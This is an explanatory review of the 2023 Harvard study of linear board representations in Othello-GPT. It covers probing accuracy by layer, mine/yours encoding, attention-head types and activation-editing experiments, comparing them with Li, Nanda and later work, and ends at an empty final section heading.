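# Linear Latent World Models in Othello-GPT: the 2023 study by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu

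## What did the study set out to test, and what was already known?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It shares the design of the GPT language models but is trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use it as a test case in a dispute about language models. The dispute is over whether a network trained to continue sequences learns only surface statistics (correlations between the items in a sequence) or can also form a world model (an internal encoding of the process that generated the sequences). For Othello-GPT, a world model would be an encoding of the board.

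In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu of Harvard University trained a family of these networks, with one to eight layers. They examined whether each network encodes the board in a simple form and whether its predictions depend on that encoding. They open their poster by asking whether large language models have world models at all, which a 60-move board game can't settle. Two earlier pieces of work had already answered part of the narrower question they could test.

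### The game and the network

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with a shared stock of discs, black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the centre at the start, two of each colour. To move legally, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips every disc flanked in this way. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black always moves first, and a player with no legal move forfeits the turn.

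Discs never leave their squares, so a list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied. Colours are harder to work out. A disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board, so finding its current colour requires tracing the flips.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built the original Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. They treated each game as a sentence and each move as a word, with one word for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The input doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network had to learn which moves are legal and had no strategy to imitate. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

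Li and colleagues also checked for memorisation. Of the four possible opening moves, they picked one, removed every game that began with it, a quarter of the game tree, and retrained the model. The error rate was still only 0.02%. That rules out recall of whole games, but not subtler statistical shortcuts.

The network has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and about 25 million adjustable parameters; Hazineh and colleagues abbreviate this size as 8L8H. For every move in the list it starts with a vector of 512 numbers that stands for the square. Each layer then makes two additions to that vector:

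- x′ = x + Attention(x), where the attention heads bring in information from earlier moves in the list
- x″ = x′ + MLP(x′), where a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each position on its own

Because each layer adds to the vector, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is the activation vector. After the last layer, a linear map converts the activation vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each possible move. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

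### Reading and editing activations

Researchers train a probe to test whether an activation vector carries information about the board. They freeze the network, run it on games whose boards they know, and fit a separate small model that predicts the board from the activations. A linear probe has the form Wz + b, where z is the activation vector and W and b are fitted. For Othello it maps 512 inputs to 192 outputs, three scores for each of the 64 squares. Because a linear probe can only take weighted sums, it can do little computing itself.

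That matters because a stronger probe might compute the board itself. In his March 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda gives the extreme case, in which a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board from scratch. The probe's accuracy would then be no evidence of whether the network had also worked out the board.

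Even a probe that works as intended shows only that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer even though probes found little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an older experiment in which researchers deleted the information a probe had found and saw that the probe's accuracy need not reflect how important that information was to the task.

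Researchers therefore use a second tool, the intervention. They change an activation vector while the network is running, so that it encodes a different board, and let the remaining layers finish. If the network then predicts the legal moves of the new board, the encoding has a causal role in its predictions.

### A board that looked nonlinear

Li and colleagues used both tools. Their probes classified each square as black, white or empty, and the linear ones did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20% in any layer. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, but linear probes on an untrained network already reached about 27%, so training had apparently added very little that a linear probe could find.

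Probes with one extra nonlinear layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same nonlinear probes stayed above 25%, which is fairly good evidence that the probes were detecting something the trained network had computed. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and that its encoding is essentially nonlinear. The evidence did not establish the second claim, because *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe doesn't show that a structure is absent. Here, the failure showed only that black, white and empty were not linearly readable.

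Their interventions were laborious. To flip one disc, they adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch between the probe's output and the desired board. They argued that one edit was not enough because later layers also draw on unedited information, and they observed that the next layer partly undid the change. So they edited layer 4, ran the next layer, edited again, and continued through layer 8.

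For each of 1,000 cases, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. The network averaged 2.68 errors per case without the edits and 0.12 with them. On a second set of 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more striking because those boards could not have appeared in the network's training, yet it still almost always produced the right moves.

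### Mine and yours

Nanda found these results convincing but was suspicious of the methods, because gradient descent can push activations far from anything the network would produce by itself. He expected simpler tools to work on a well-understood encoding. He spent a weekend, about 20 hours, studying the network that Li and colleagues had released. Some of its neurons (single units in the feed-forward parts) responded on every other move. On odd-numbered moves, one of them appeared to detect a white disc on one square together with a black disc on another, and on even-numbered moves, the same pair with the colours swapped.

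This is because the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than encoding its colour directly. Legal moves depend only on this distinction, so they stay the same if all the colours are swapped along with the player to move.

The first two moves of the federation's sample game show that a disc's "mine" or "yours" label can change independently of its colour. Black opens on C4, which flips the white disc on D4. White replies on C3 and flips D4 back. The disc on E4 is black throughout, but its label changes from "yours" (the opponent's) after the first move, when White is to play, to "mine" after the second, when Black is to play. D4 is black after the first move and white after the second, but it stays "yours" because it belongs to the opponent of the player to move both times.

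A linear probe cannot separate black discs from white ones when the model represents each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × p = +1. Suppose the activation vector carries m and p, each along its own direction. A linear probe can compute only a·m + b·p + k, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which together force k above zero. The two white cases require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which force k below zero, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. A nonlinear probe can, in effect, multiply m by p, and Nanda guessed that the probes of Li and colleagues had learned to do this.

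Nanda trained one linear probe on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered moves, so p was fixed within each set. Both probes were nearly perfect, and one was close to the negative of the other. He could also flip a disc by reversing the activation vector's component along a single direction after a single layer. He tried this on only a handful of positions and called it the weakest part of the work.

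Nanda reports that before the result was known, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, predicted that the underlying encoding was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, expected it to be truly nonlinear. Later measurements support Olah's prediction. On the same released network, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports 98.6% accuracy for a linear probe with the relative labels and 74.5% with black and white. The lower figure is worse than a baseline that uses only disc placements and ignores flips, so the black/white probe may have recovered nothing about flips, the hard part of the problem.

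### Three questions for a smaller study

The Harvard group of Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang gave the fullest account of its aims in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, a longer, undated project report it wrote before the paper.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu first asked whether some representation of the board is linear, and whether it fully determines the next-move logits. They had two reasons to expect a linear one. A two-layer probe might construct a world model that the network lacks, and the network's own final step, from activation vector to logits, is linear. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a linear final step only requires the legality of moves, not the board, to be linearly readable after the last layer. The feed-forward parts of earlier layers are nonlinear and could in principle use a board stored in a nonlinear form.

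Next they asked whether an edit to one layer could replace the chain of edits that Li and colleagues had needed. They suspected that the chain was a by-product of the black/white labels. A single edit is more convenient, and it can also help show where the network uses the board, for example if editing layer 4 changes the predictions and editing layer 8 does not. A chain of edits running through to the last layer obscures this.

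Their last question was whether a network with fewer layers or fewer heads, trained in the same way, would still represent the board. This was the newest of the three questions, since neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda had tested it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained networks with 1 to 8 layers and either 1 or 8 heads on more than 20 million simulated games.

### Who found what

The group posted the short paper to the preprint server arXiv in October 2023 and presented it that year at the Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference website lists *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* under Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu, in that order.

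Chiu and colleagues gave Nanda less credit in the published paper than in the project report. In the report, they stated that he observed the linear encoding first and that his post directly influenced their investigation. They explained in a footnote that the one difference was that he fitted separate maps for odd and even moves, while they fitted a single map to relabelled squares, and they called the two representations equivalent. In the published paper, they wrote instead that his post lacked "an interpretable representation".

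The project report is the fairer of the two. Nanda states the mine/yours reading in his post's opening summary and remarks that a single probe with flipped labels would have been cleaner, which is what the Harvard group later trained. "Equivalent" is slightly too strong, because players must sometimes pass. Baldwin (2024) points out in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that after a pass, odd and even moves no longer match the same colours as before. The appendix on the rules also mistakenly has White moving first instead of Black, but this doesn't affect the mine/yours labels, because swapping the colour names doesn't change which discs belong to the player to move.

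A competing paper appeared in September 2023, a month before the Harvard preprint. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) turned the blog post into a full study, with linear probes for every layer and a systematic test of edits. Hazineh and colleagues do not cite it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) credits Li, Nanda and their co-authors with the finding that the board is represented linearly, and cites the Harvard study for extending it to networks of different sizes, down to one layer and one head.

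## Where in the network can the board be read, and how does it form?

The Harvard group fitted linear probes to every layer of its largest network, 8L8H, to find where the board becomes readable. According to the project report by Chiu and colleagues, the group ran the frozen network on more than 1 million games. Each game supplied 59 pairs of an activation vector and the matching board, so every probe had at least 59 million training examples.

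Each probe is a linear function, Wz + b, where W has 512 × 192 = 98,304 weights. For each square, it predicts the highest-scoring of three states. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu fitted one set of probes to the labels black, white and empty, and another to mine, yours and empty. They then measured the share of squares that each probe classified correctly on held-out data.

| Layer | Black/white (%) | Mine/yours (%) | Wrong squares per board, mine/yours | Mine/yours on the released network (%) |
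|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 5.9 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 3.3 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 1.9 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 1.1 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 0.6 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 99.5 |

The last column holds the figures that Nanda and colleagues obtained on the network that Li and colleagues had released.

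Per-square accuracy makes the early layers look better than they are, because a probe with 90.8% accuracy still gets about six squares wrong per board on average. By layer 4 the probe averages about one wrong square per board, and from layer 6 onwards about one for every three boards.

If errors on different squares were independent, about 73% of boards (0.995^64) would be entirely correct in the last three layers. The same calculation gives 33% after layer 4 and 0.2% after layer 1. But errors probably cluster, because one missed capture can assign a whole row of discs to the wrong player. Nanda and colleagues also found that their probes were less accurate towards the end of the game. Clustering leaves more boards free of errors for the same number of wrong squares, so 73% is probably too low. The share can't be below about 68%, since an average of 0.32 wrong squares per board means at most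 32% of boards contain an error.

The black/white probe makes about 16 errors per board at every layer. Over the 59 positions of a full game, an average of 34 squares hold a disc. If the probe identifies every empty square correctly, all 16 errors fall on those 34 discs, and it classifies their colour correctly only about 53% of the time. That is barely better than chance, which would explain why the error count doesn't fall in deeper layers.

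### Agreement with Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg

Nanda and colleagues trained their probes on up to 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000. Their mine/yours results are within 0.1 percentage points of the Harvard figures at every layer, if their first column, x⁰, refers to the activations after layer 1.

The paper defines x⁰ as the vector before the first layer, which carries only the latest move and its place in the move list. A probe could hardly read 90.9% of the board from that. The paper reports elsewhere that a probe at this point can tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. The linear black/white row does seem to start before the first layer, at 62.2%, so the two rows probably start at different points in the network.

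The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two groups had studied separately trained networks. Zhang and colleagues write that they trained theirs, and Chiu and colleagues add that they used the dataset Li and colleagues had released and started every model from random weights. Yet the published paper thanks Nanda and Li for open-sourcing "the Othello-GPT models". The explicit statements should probably count for more than an acknowledgement, but two groups probing the same weights would also get near-identical numbers. It is safer to conclude that the Harvard group replicated the measurement, and perhaps the network as well.

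### How much of the accuracy is trivial?

Parts of the board are very easy to track, so a probe's score needs a baseline. Nanda and colleagues report two baselines, 34% to 37% for a linear probe on a network with random weights and 61.8% for always choosing the most likely state for each square at each move number.

The random-network figure is too low to be a useful baseline. Pranjal Garg puts chance at 46% in *How High Is 0.6?*, and Li and colleagues had reached about 73% accuracy with linear probes on an untrained network, though they used black/white labels.

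Garg built a more demanding baseline in stages, using classifiers with no access to the network's activations. A classifier given only the move number and the square scored 62%. Adding information about the last four moves raised this to 66%. The final version's inputs also included whether anyone had played on the square, which player had, and how long ago. These inputs in effect describe a board on which no disc is ever flipped, and the classifier scored 81% with the mine/yours labels.

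The remaining 19 percentage points depend on flips, and a linear probe on the released network recovered 92% of those points. Garg also found that adding the activation vector to a linear probe that already had the placement record raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9% with mine/yours labels, but made no difference with black/white labels.

The early layers in the Harvard table look weaker when measured against the 81% floor. Layer 1 recovers only about half of the remaining 19 points. The share rises to 73% at layer 2, 85% at layer 3, 91% at layer 4, 95% at layer 5 and 97% after that. These percentages are approximate because they combine samples from two studies.

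Even the half at layer 1 may overstate how much the network has computed. Apart from the distance to the last move, Garg's classifier uses information from one square at a time. A disc is more likely to have been flipped if the opponent has since played several moves around it, and a classifier that used such clues could beat 81% without computing any captures. Garg acknowledges that a baseline with rough rules for flips would score higher. Such clues could explain some of the first layer's lead, but they are much less likely to explain 99.5%.

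### Is there a second copy, and do the directions have a structure?

A linear probe finds one way to read the board, and the network could hold others. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested this after layer 5. Its linear probes, one for each square, were trained on 50,000 games and reached 99.4% accuracy. A square's three possible states differ along two directions. After the activations' components along those two directions were removed, a newly trained probe scored 33%, which the paper describes as random guessing and takes as proof that the linear representation is unique.

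The result is evidence against a second linear copy at that layer, but the accuracy is oddly low. A probe with no useful information could score above 40% on an ordinary sample of positions by always answering "empty". Either the test weighted the three states equally or the retraining went wrong.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether the 192 directions of an ordinary probe share any parts. An ordinary probe learns "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" separately. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of the three states, with the same three state vectors used for every square. It turns the activation vector into a small matrix B and scores each pair of square and state as rᵀBf.

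Using 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the ordinary probe's weights. A general compression of the ordinary probe to the same size reached only 85%, so the probe's accuracy at this size depends on the split into squares and states.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never sees. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues found that the row and column distance between two squares explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors. When they replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, distance still explained 24%, so some of the geometry comes from the statistics of Othello positions. They do not claim that the network itself stores squares and states separately.

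### From a list of moves to a board

The network can most easily compute which squares are empty, since it only has to carry each move forward to later positions in the list. Attention heads do this by giving each position a weight and adding a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector.

Nanda and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% to 98.9% across the first set of attention heads, before the first feed-forward layer had run. They also calculated from the weights what these heads output when a move has occurred. This output points in roughly the opposite direction to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite.

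Next, the network needs to know who placed each disc. Players normally alternate, so a head can follow one player by attending to every other move. Zhang and colleagues sorted the heads of 8L8H into four types:

- "mine" heads attend to moves by the player about to move
- "theirs" heads attend to moves by the player who has just moved
- last-token heads attend only to the last move or the one before it
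- first-token heads attend only to the first move of the game

Each layer has eight heads, so one head makes up 12.5% of its layer.

| Layer | Mine (%) | Theirs (%) | Last token (%) | First token (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
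| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 0 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 24.2 |

The mine and theirs heads in early layers attend to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers concentrate on recent moves.

Nanda and colleagues point out that the network cannot track flipped discs by replaying the game one move at a time, because this would take about 60 layers. But they found that a linear probe could read which discs the latest move had flipped. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, rose from about 75 in the earliest layer to 97 in the sixth.

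Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe earlier work by Lin and colleagues that traced one such update to a single neuron. When a move flanks opposing discs, the neuron fires and changes the encoded board to flip them. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, report a similar order overall, with fixed features such as the board's edges in early layers and changing discs in deeper ones.

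Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu infer that the board is largely final from layer 5 onwards, and they use this to explain why their edits to late layers failed. In support, they say that layers 1 to 4 contain only "mine" and "theirs" attention heads and that other types appear later, but in their own table 37.5% of heads in layer 1 and 25% in layer 2 are "other". They also write that first-token heads occur only in layers 7 and 8, but name a head in layer 6 as an example.

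A bigger difficulty is that mine and theirs heads still make up 87% of the heads in layers 5 and 6, and the sharp change comes at layer 7. Chiu and colleagues say they don't know what first-token heads do, and they mention evidence that a head that attends to the first token may simply be inactive.

The probe results better support the idea that the board representation finishes forming early. Chiu and colleagues say accuracy converged after layer 5, but the average number of wrong squares still falls by almost half between layers 5 and 6, so layer 6 is a better cutoff. Even then, the probe shows only when the board becomes readable, since a network could keep changing the encoding without affecting the score.

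The heads also provide weak evidence that 8L8H was the released network. In the first layer of the released network, Nanda and colleagues identify heads 4 and 7 as following "my" moves and heads 1, 3 and 8 as following "yours". The Harvard table has three "mine" heads and two "theirs" heads in layer 1, and the text gives head 1 as an example of "mine" and head 4 as an example of "theirs". The two accounts fit the same network if the two groups used the labels in opposite senses. This is a reason not to count the study as an independent replication.

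### Smaller networks and other models

The group tested how often its five networks predicted a legal move, using 29,500 predictions from 500 games. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, which works out to about three illegal predictions per game. The other four scored between 98.6% and 99.9%, and the highest score means about one illegal prediction every 17 games.

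Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that probes could read the board about equally well at a given layer, whatever the network's total depth. After layer 1, for example, probes performed similarly on networks with one, four and eight layers. The first layer seems to do much the same job whether or not other layers follow it. A one-layer network therefore has a rough board in its activations, although the researchers' edits gave no sign that the network uses it.

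The similarity also complicates the account of the heads. The one-layer network with eight heads has "mine" and "theirs" heads, but a network with one head per layer cannot assign a separate head to each player in the same layer. If the board is just as readable in that network, specialised heads are one way to gather the moves but are not required.

The mine/yours encoding also appears in networks trained on variants of Othello. In *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers trained transformers on individual variants and on mixtures of them. Linear probes could classify squares as mine, yours or empty in every variant, though less accurately in early layers and in networks trained on a mixture.

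Evidence from larger language models is harder to compare. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They looked for a linear map aligning one model's final-layer activations with another's, rather than probing for the state of each square, and found cosine similarities from about 73% to 97% on randomly generated games. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

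That is doubtful, because the aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models trained on that much data still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. They can hardly share an accurate representation of the board, so their similarity must come largely from something else, such as which squares the players have already used.

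## Does changing the encoded board change the predicted moves?

To find out whether the network uses the board that the probes can read, the Harvard group edited the encoded board and looked at how the network then scored possible next moves.

### Editing a single layer

The network predicts the next move from the last position in the move list, so the edit targets the activation vector z at that position after one chosen layer. Chiu and colleagues describe four steps:

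1. Read the encoded board from z with the frozen probe, which gives 192 scores, s = Wz + b.
2. Change s to s′, the scores for the desired board, for example with one disc switched from "yours" to "mine".
3. Search for a vector z′ that makes the probe output s′.
4. Put z′ in place of z and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Step 3 uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a trial vector z\* to shrink the mismatch between Wz\* + b and s′. The group has to search because the probe has no inverse. The vector has 512 unknowns, and the target scores give at most 192 equations. If z′ is a solution, so is z′ + u for any u with Wu = 0, and these vectors u span at least 320 dimensions.

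The number of real constraints may be even lower. A probe's probabilities depend only on the differences between a square's three scores, so adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues also point out. That leaves two constraints per square, or 128 in total. Nanda reached the same figure when he estimated how much of the activation vector the board takes up.

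Because there are so many solutions, the result depends on where the search starts. Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers, (3, 1), a probe computes their sum, 4, and the target sum is 0. Gradient descent from (3, 1) lowers both numbers equally and stops at (1, −1). This corrects the sum and preserves the difference of 2 between the numbers, which the probe doesn't measure. A search that starts from (0, 0) stops immediately because the sum is already 0, and the difference is lost.

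With the full probe, each step of plain gradient descent is also a weighted sum of the rows of W, so a search that starts from z leaves unchanged the part of z that doesn't affect the probe's output. If the loss is squared error and the search converges, it finds the smallest possible edit, z′ = z + W⁺(s′ − s), where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none).

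Neither the paper nor the project report states the starting point, the loss or the number of steps. Starting from z is the obvious choice, and Li and colleagues did so with their nonlinear probe. The success of the edits doesn't show whether they started from z, because Baldwin later got fairly good predictions even after overwriting the whole vector.

The method is attractive because it sets the scores of all 64 squares at once. Baldwin's simpler edits added a probe direction for one square, and this sometimes disturbed another. In one example, turning A1 black also turned B2 black in the encoded board, because the directions for the two squares overlap. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal on the intended board. A search that holds B2's scores fixed should avoid this, at least as measured by the probe. The practical gain may be small, though, because Li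 and colleagues added a penalty for disturbing other squares and it didn't clearly help. The average number of errors was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it.

### Flipping one disc at a time

The group's first test used latent saliency maps, which Li and colleagues had introduced. The researchers pick one possible move, flip each disc on the encoded board in turn, and record how much the move's logit changes. Plotted on the board, these changes show which discs matter for that move.

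If the network uses the board, the rules of Othello determine what the map should look like. After Black opens on C4, there are black discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5 and one white disc on E5. White can reply on C3 because D4 lies between C3 and E5. Flipping D4 or E5 makes this move illegal, so either flip should lower its score, while flipping any of the other three discs should do little. White can't play on B4 but could if D4 or E4 were white, so flipping either disc should raise the score of B4.

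A correct map doesn't highlight every disc that a move would capture. If two opposing discs stand in a row before the player's own disc, flipping the farther one shortens the capture but leaves the move legal. Li and colleagues also note that a move capturing along two lines stays legal when an edit breaks one of them.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu show maps for three games of different lengths, including one in the paper itself, all with edits at layer 6. Flips that would make a move legal generally raised its score, and flips that would make it illegal lowered it. This is good evidence that the network uses more than a record of occupied squares, since flipping a disc leaves its square occupied. The discs that don't affect a move serve as a rough control, because the maps would not pick out the relevant discs if any disturbance to the vector changed the score.

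But the group judged the maps by eye, and chose layer 6 after noticing that map quality varied between layers. A change in a logit also doesn't show whether the network now treats the move as legal. In Nanda's early experiments, legal moves had log-probabilities of about −2 and illegal ones about −11. He gives the example of an edit that raises a newly legal move from −11 to −4. That multiplies the move's probability by about 1,100 and would look like a complete success on a saliency map, but the probability is still only 1.8%, compared with 13.5% for a move that was legal all along.

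### Swapping one game's board for another's

The second test used pairs of games that differ only in their last move. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu call these the played-move and alternate-move sequences. They gave the network the alternate-move sequence and edited one layer so that it encoded the board produced by the played-move sequence. If the network relies on the encoded board, its logits should then match those it gives when it receives the played-move sequence as input.

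The two boards can differ on many squares, since each move fills a different square and may flip different discs. Both boards come from legal play. The comparison is with the network's own predictions, so mistakes that the network would have made anyway don't count against an edit.

The paper doesn't discuss a useful consequence of comparing two games that differ only in their last move. Each position in Othello-GPT can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the activations before the last move are identical in both games. Copying the entire last vector from one game into the other, at any layer, would therefore reproduce the first game's logits exactly. The test in effect measures how much of the difference that affects the logits lies in the part of the vector that the probe reads.

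Neither write-up specifies whether the group took the target scores s′ from an idealised board or from the probe's reading of the other game. The probe's reading could contain extra information, such as how strongly the network encodes each square.

The group measured success with cosine similarity. For two lists of logits a and b, this is a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. They calculated the similarity between the model's logits and the target logits with and without the edit, averaged each over 50 games, and plotted the difference for every layer and game length.

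The edits raised the similarity most in the middle layers and early in the game. The 4-layer network with one head per layer has 4 attention heads, compared with 64 in 8L8H, but it showed much the same pattern, with the largest effect again about halfway through its layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu conclude that a network can be very small and still use a linear encoding of the board. Their evidence for this is a resemblance between plots.

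### What the similarity score can hide

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how similar the two games were before the edit. Suppose each position has four legal moves, three of them shared, and the network gives every legal move a score of 1 and every other move 0. The dot product is 3 and each list of scores has Euclidean length 2, so the similarity starts at 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75 and a perfect edit can add only 0.25.

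Other pairs leave much more room for improvement. After Black opens on C4, White can reply on C5 or E3. Black then has five legal moves in either case, but only F6 is legal in both. The starting similarity is 0.2, and a perfect edit would add 0.8. A plot of raw improvements can therefore make one edit look three times as effective as another when both worked perfectly. Dividing each improvement by the largest possible improvement for that pair would have removed this problem.

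The score can also rise when an edit only partly works. In the four-move example, suppose the edit removes the newly illegal move from the predictions but doesn't add the newly legal one. The similarity rises from 0.75 to 0.87, nearly half of the possible gain. If the edit instead replaces the old move with another illegal move, the similarity stays at 0.75.

Another problem is that adding the same number to every logit changes the cosine similarity but not the probabilities. In the four-move example, adding 1 to all 60 logits raises the similarity before the edit from 0.75 to 0.99, so even a perfect edit would appear to do almost nothing. The group doesn't mention centring the logits, which makes the absolute similarity values hard to interpret. They did recognise part of the problem, as they suspected that the differences between game lengths had more to do with comparing sparse and dense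 lists of logits than with the network.

Fifty games is also a small sample. The group didn't count how many illegal moves the network predicted after an edit, or report a control with random edits of the same size. That control would be easy to beat, because a random edit is unlikely to push 60 scores towards a particular target. An edit towards the board after some third move would be a more informative control. If it raised the similarity nearly as much, the gain would come mostly from erasing the alternate move.

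The tests show that changing the encoded board can move the predictions in the expected direction. Given these gaps, though, they don't support the project report's boldest claim, that the encoded board can "fully prescribe and control" the network's predictions. Full control would require the edited logits to match the target almost perfectly, but the group reports averages of a measure that can be high without any edit. If the search started from z, the edit also preserved at least 320 dimensions of the original vector, which could still have influenced the prediction. In the published paper, Zhang and colleagues stay closer to what the tests show, describing the board as causally steering the network's decisions.

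### Edits at every layer

Nanda and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that the network uses a linear encoding of the board. Their edit is simpler than the Harvard group's. To change a square, they multiply the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" by a chosen strength and add it to the activation vector at every layer.

They tested the edit on 1,000 cases and counted errors in the same way as Li and colleagues.

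| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with nonlinear probe | Errors with linear directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Errors are counted among as many top-ranked moves as there are legal moves, so each illegal move included leaves out a legal one. Errors therefore come in pairs, and an average of 0.10 errors means that at most 5% of the flipping cases contained any mistake. The average of 0.02 means that at most 1% of the erasing cases did.

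The count is lenient in one respect. It takes the number of legal moves as given, so a newly legal move with a weak score still counts as correct if it ranks above every illegal move. Lee and colleagues instead counted a move as predicted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. They also edited every layer, on 1,000 samples, and found close to zero errors even when they changed several squares at once. However, they tried a range of edit strengths on each sample, so their result is better evidence that a suitable strength exists for each sample than that one strength works for all of them.

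Success at every layer doesn't require a very precise direction, either. *MetaOthello* reports edits on networks trained on two variants of the game. In one pairing, the probe directions for the two variants had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, yet directions from standard Othello changed the other variant's board about as well as its own directions did. These experiments can show that a direction affects the board, but not that it is exactly the one the network uses.

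### Is one layer enough?

Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed properly only when they edited enough layers. They suggested two reasons, leftover information from earlier layers and self-repair by the network. These match what Li and colleagues had said about their own chain of edits.

Another experiment in the study suggests that later layers could use the separate encoding of newly flipped discs to restore the original board after an edit. Subtracting only the "flipped" direction for such a disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. An edit to the "mine" and "yours" directions may leave this second signal in place.

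Yet editing a single layer can work. Nanda's early edits after layer 4 often succeeded, and in one case where this failed, editing after layer 3 worked. Baldwin flipped two discs at once after layer 4 and got nearly perfect predictions. Both show only a few examples of such edits, and both had to tune the edit strength.

Edit strength may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a disc's component along the "mine" direction is −4, which means "yours". Adding 1 at one layer leaves it at −3, which still means "yours". Adding 1 at eight layers brings it to +4, which means "mine", if nothing in between undoes the change. Editing more layers therefore also makes the total edit larger, so comparing one layer with eight is fair only if the researcher tunes the strength separately for each. The Harvard method has less of this problem because its search continues until the probe's output matches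 the desired board.

The targets also differ. In a board swap, the earlier positions fit both games equally well, so they give later layers no information that contradicts the new board. When Nanda and colleagues flip a single disc, the move history still implies the original colour, and attention heads in later layers can restore that information. A single edit should therefore be more likely to work in the Harvard test.

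The Harvard measure also gives credit for partial success. An edit can raise the average similarity noticeably even if the network still ranks an illegal move above a newly legal one, which Nanda and colleagues would count as two errors. The two sets of results are compatible if one edit in a middle layer usually shifts the predictions towards the new board, but several edits are needed to get the legal moves almost entirely right. Running the Harvard edit on the 1,000 cases of Li and colleagues, one layer at a time, would test this. *MetaOthello*, which also edits all eight layers, lists single-layer tests as work still to be done and warns that editing every layer may be more than is necessary.

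## Why did the edits fail in late layers, late games and one-layer models?

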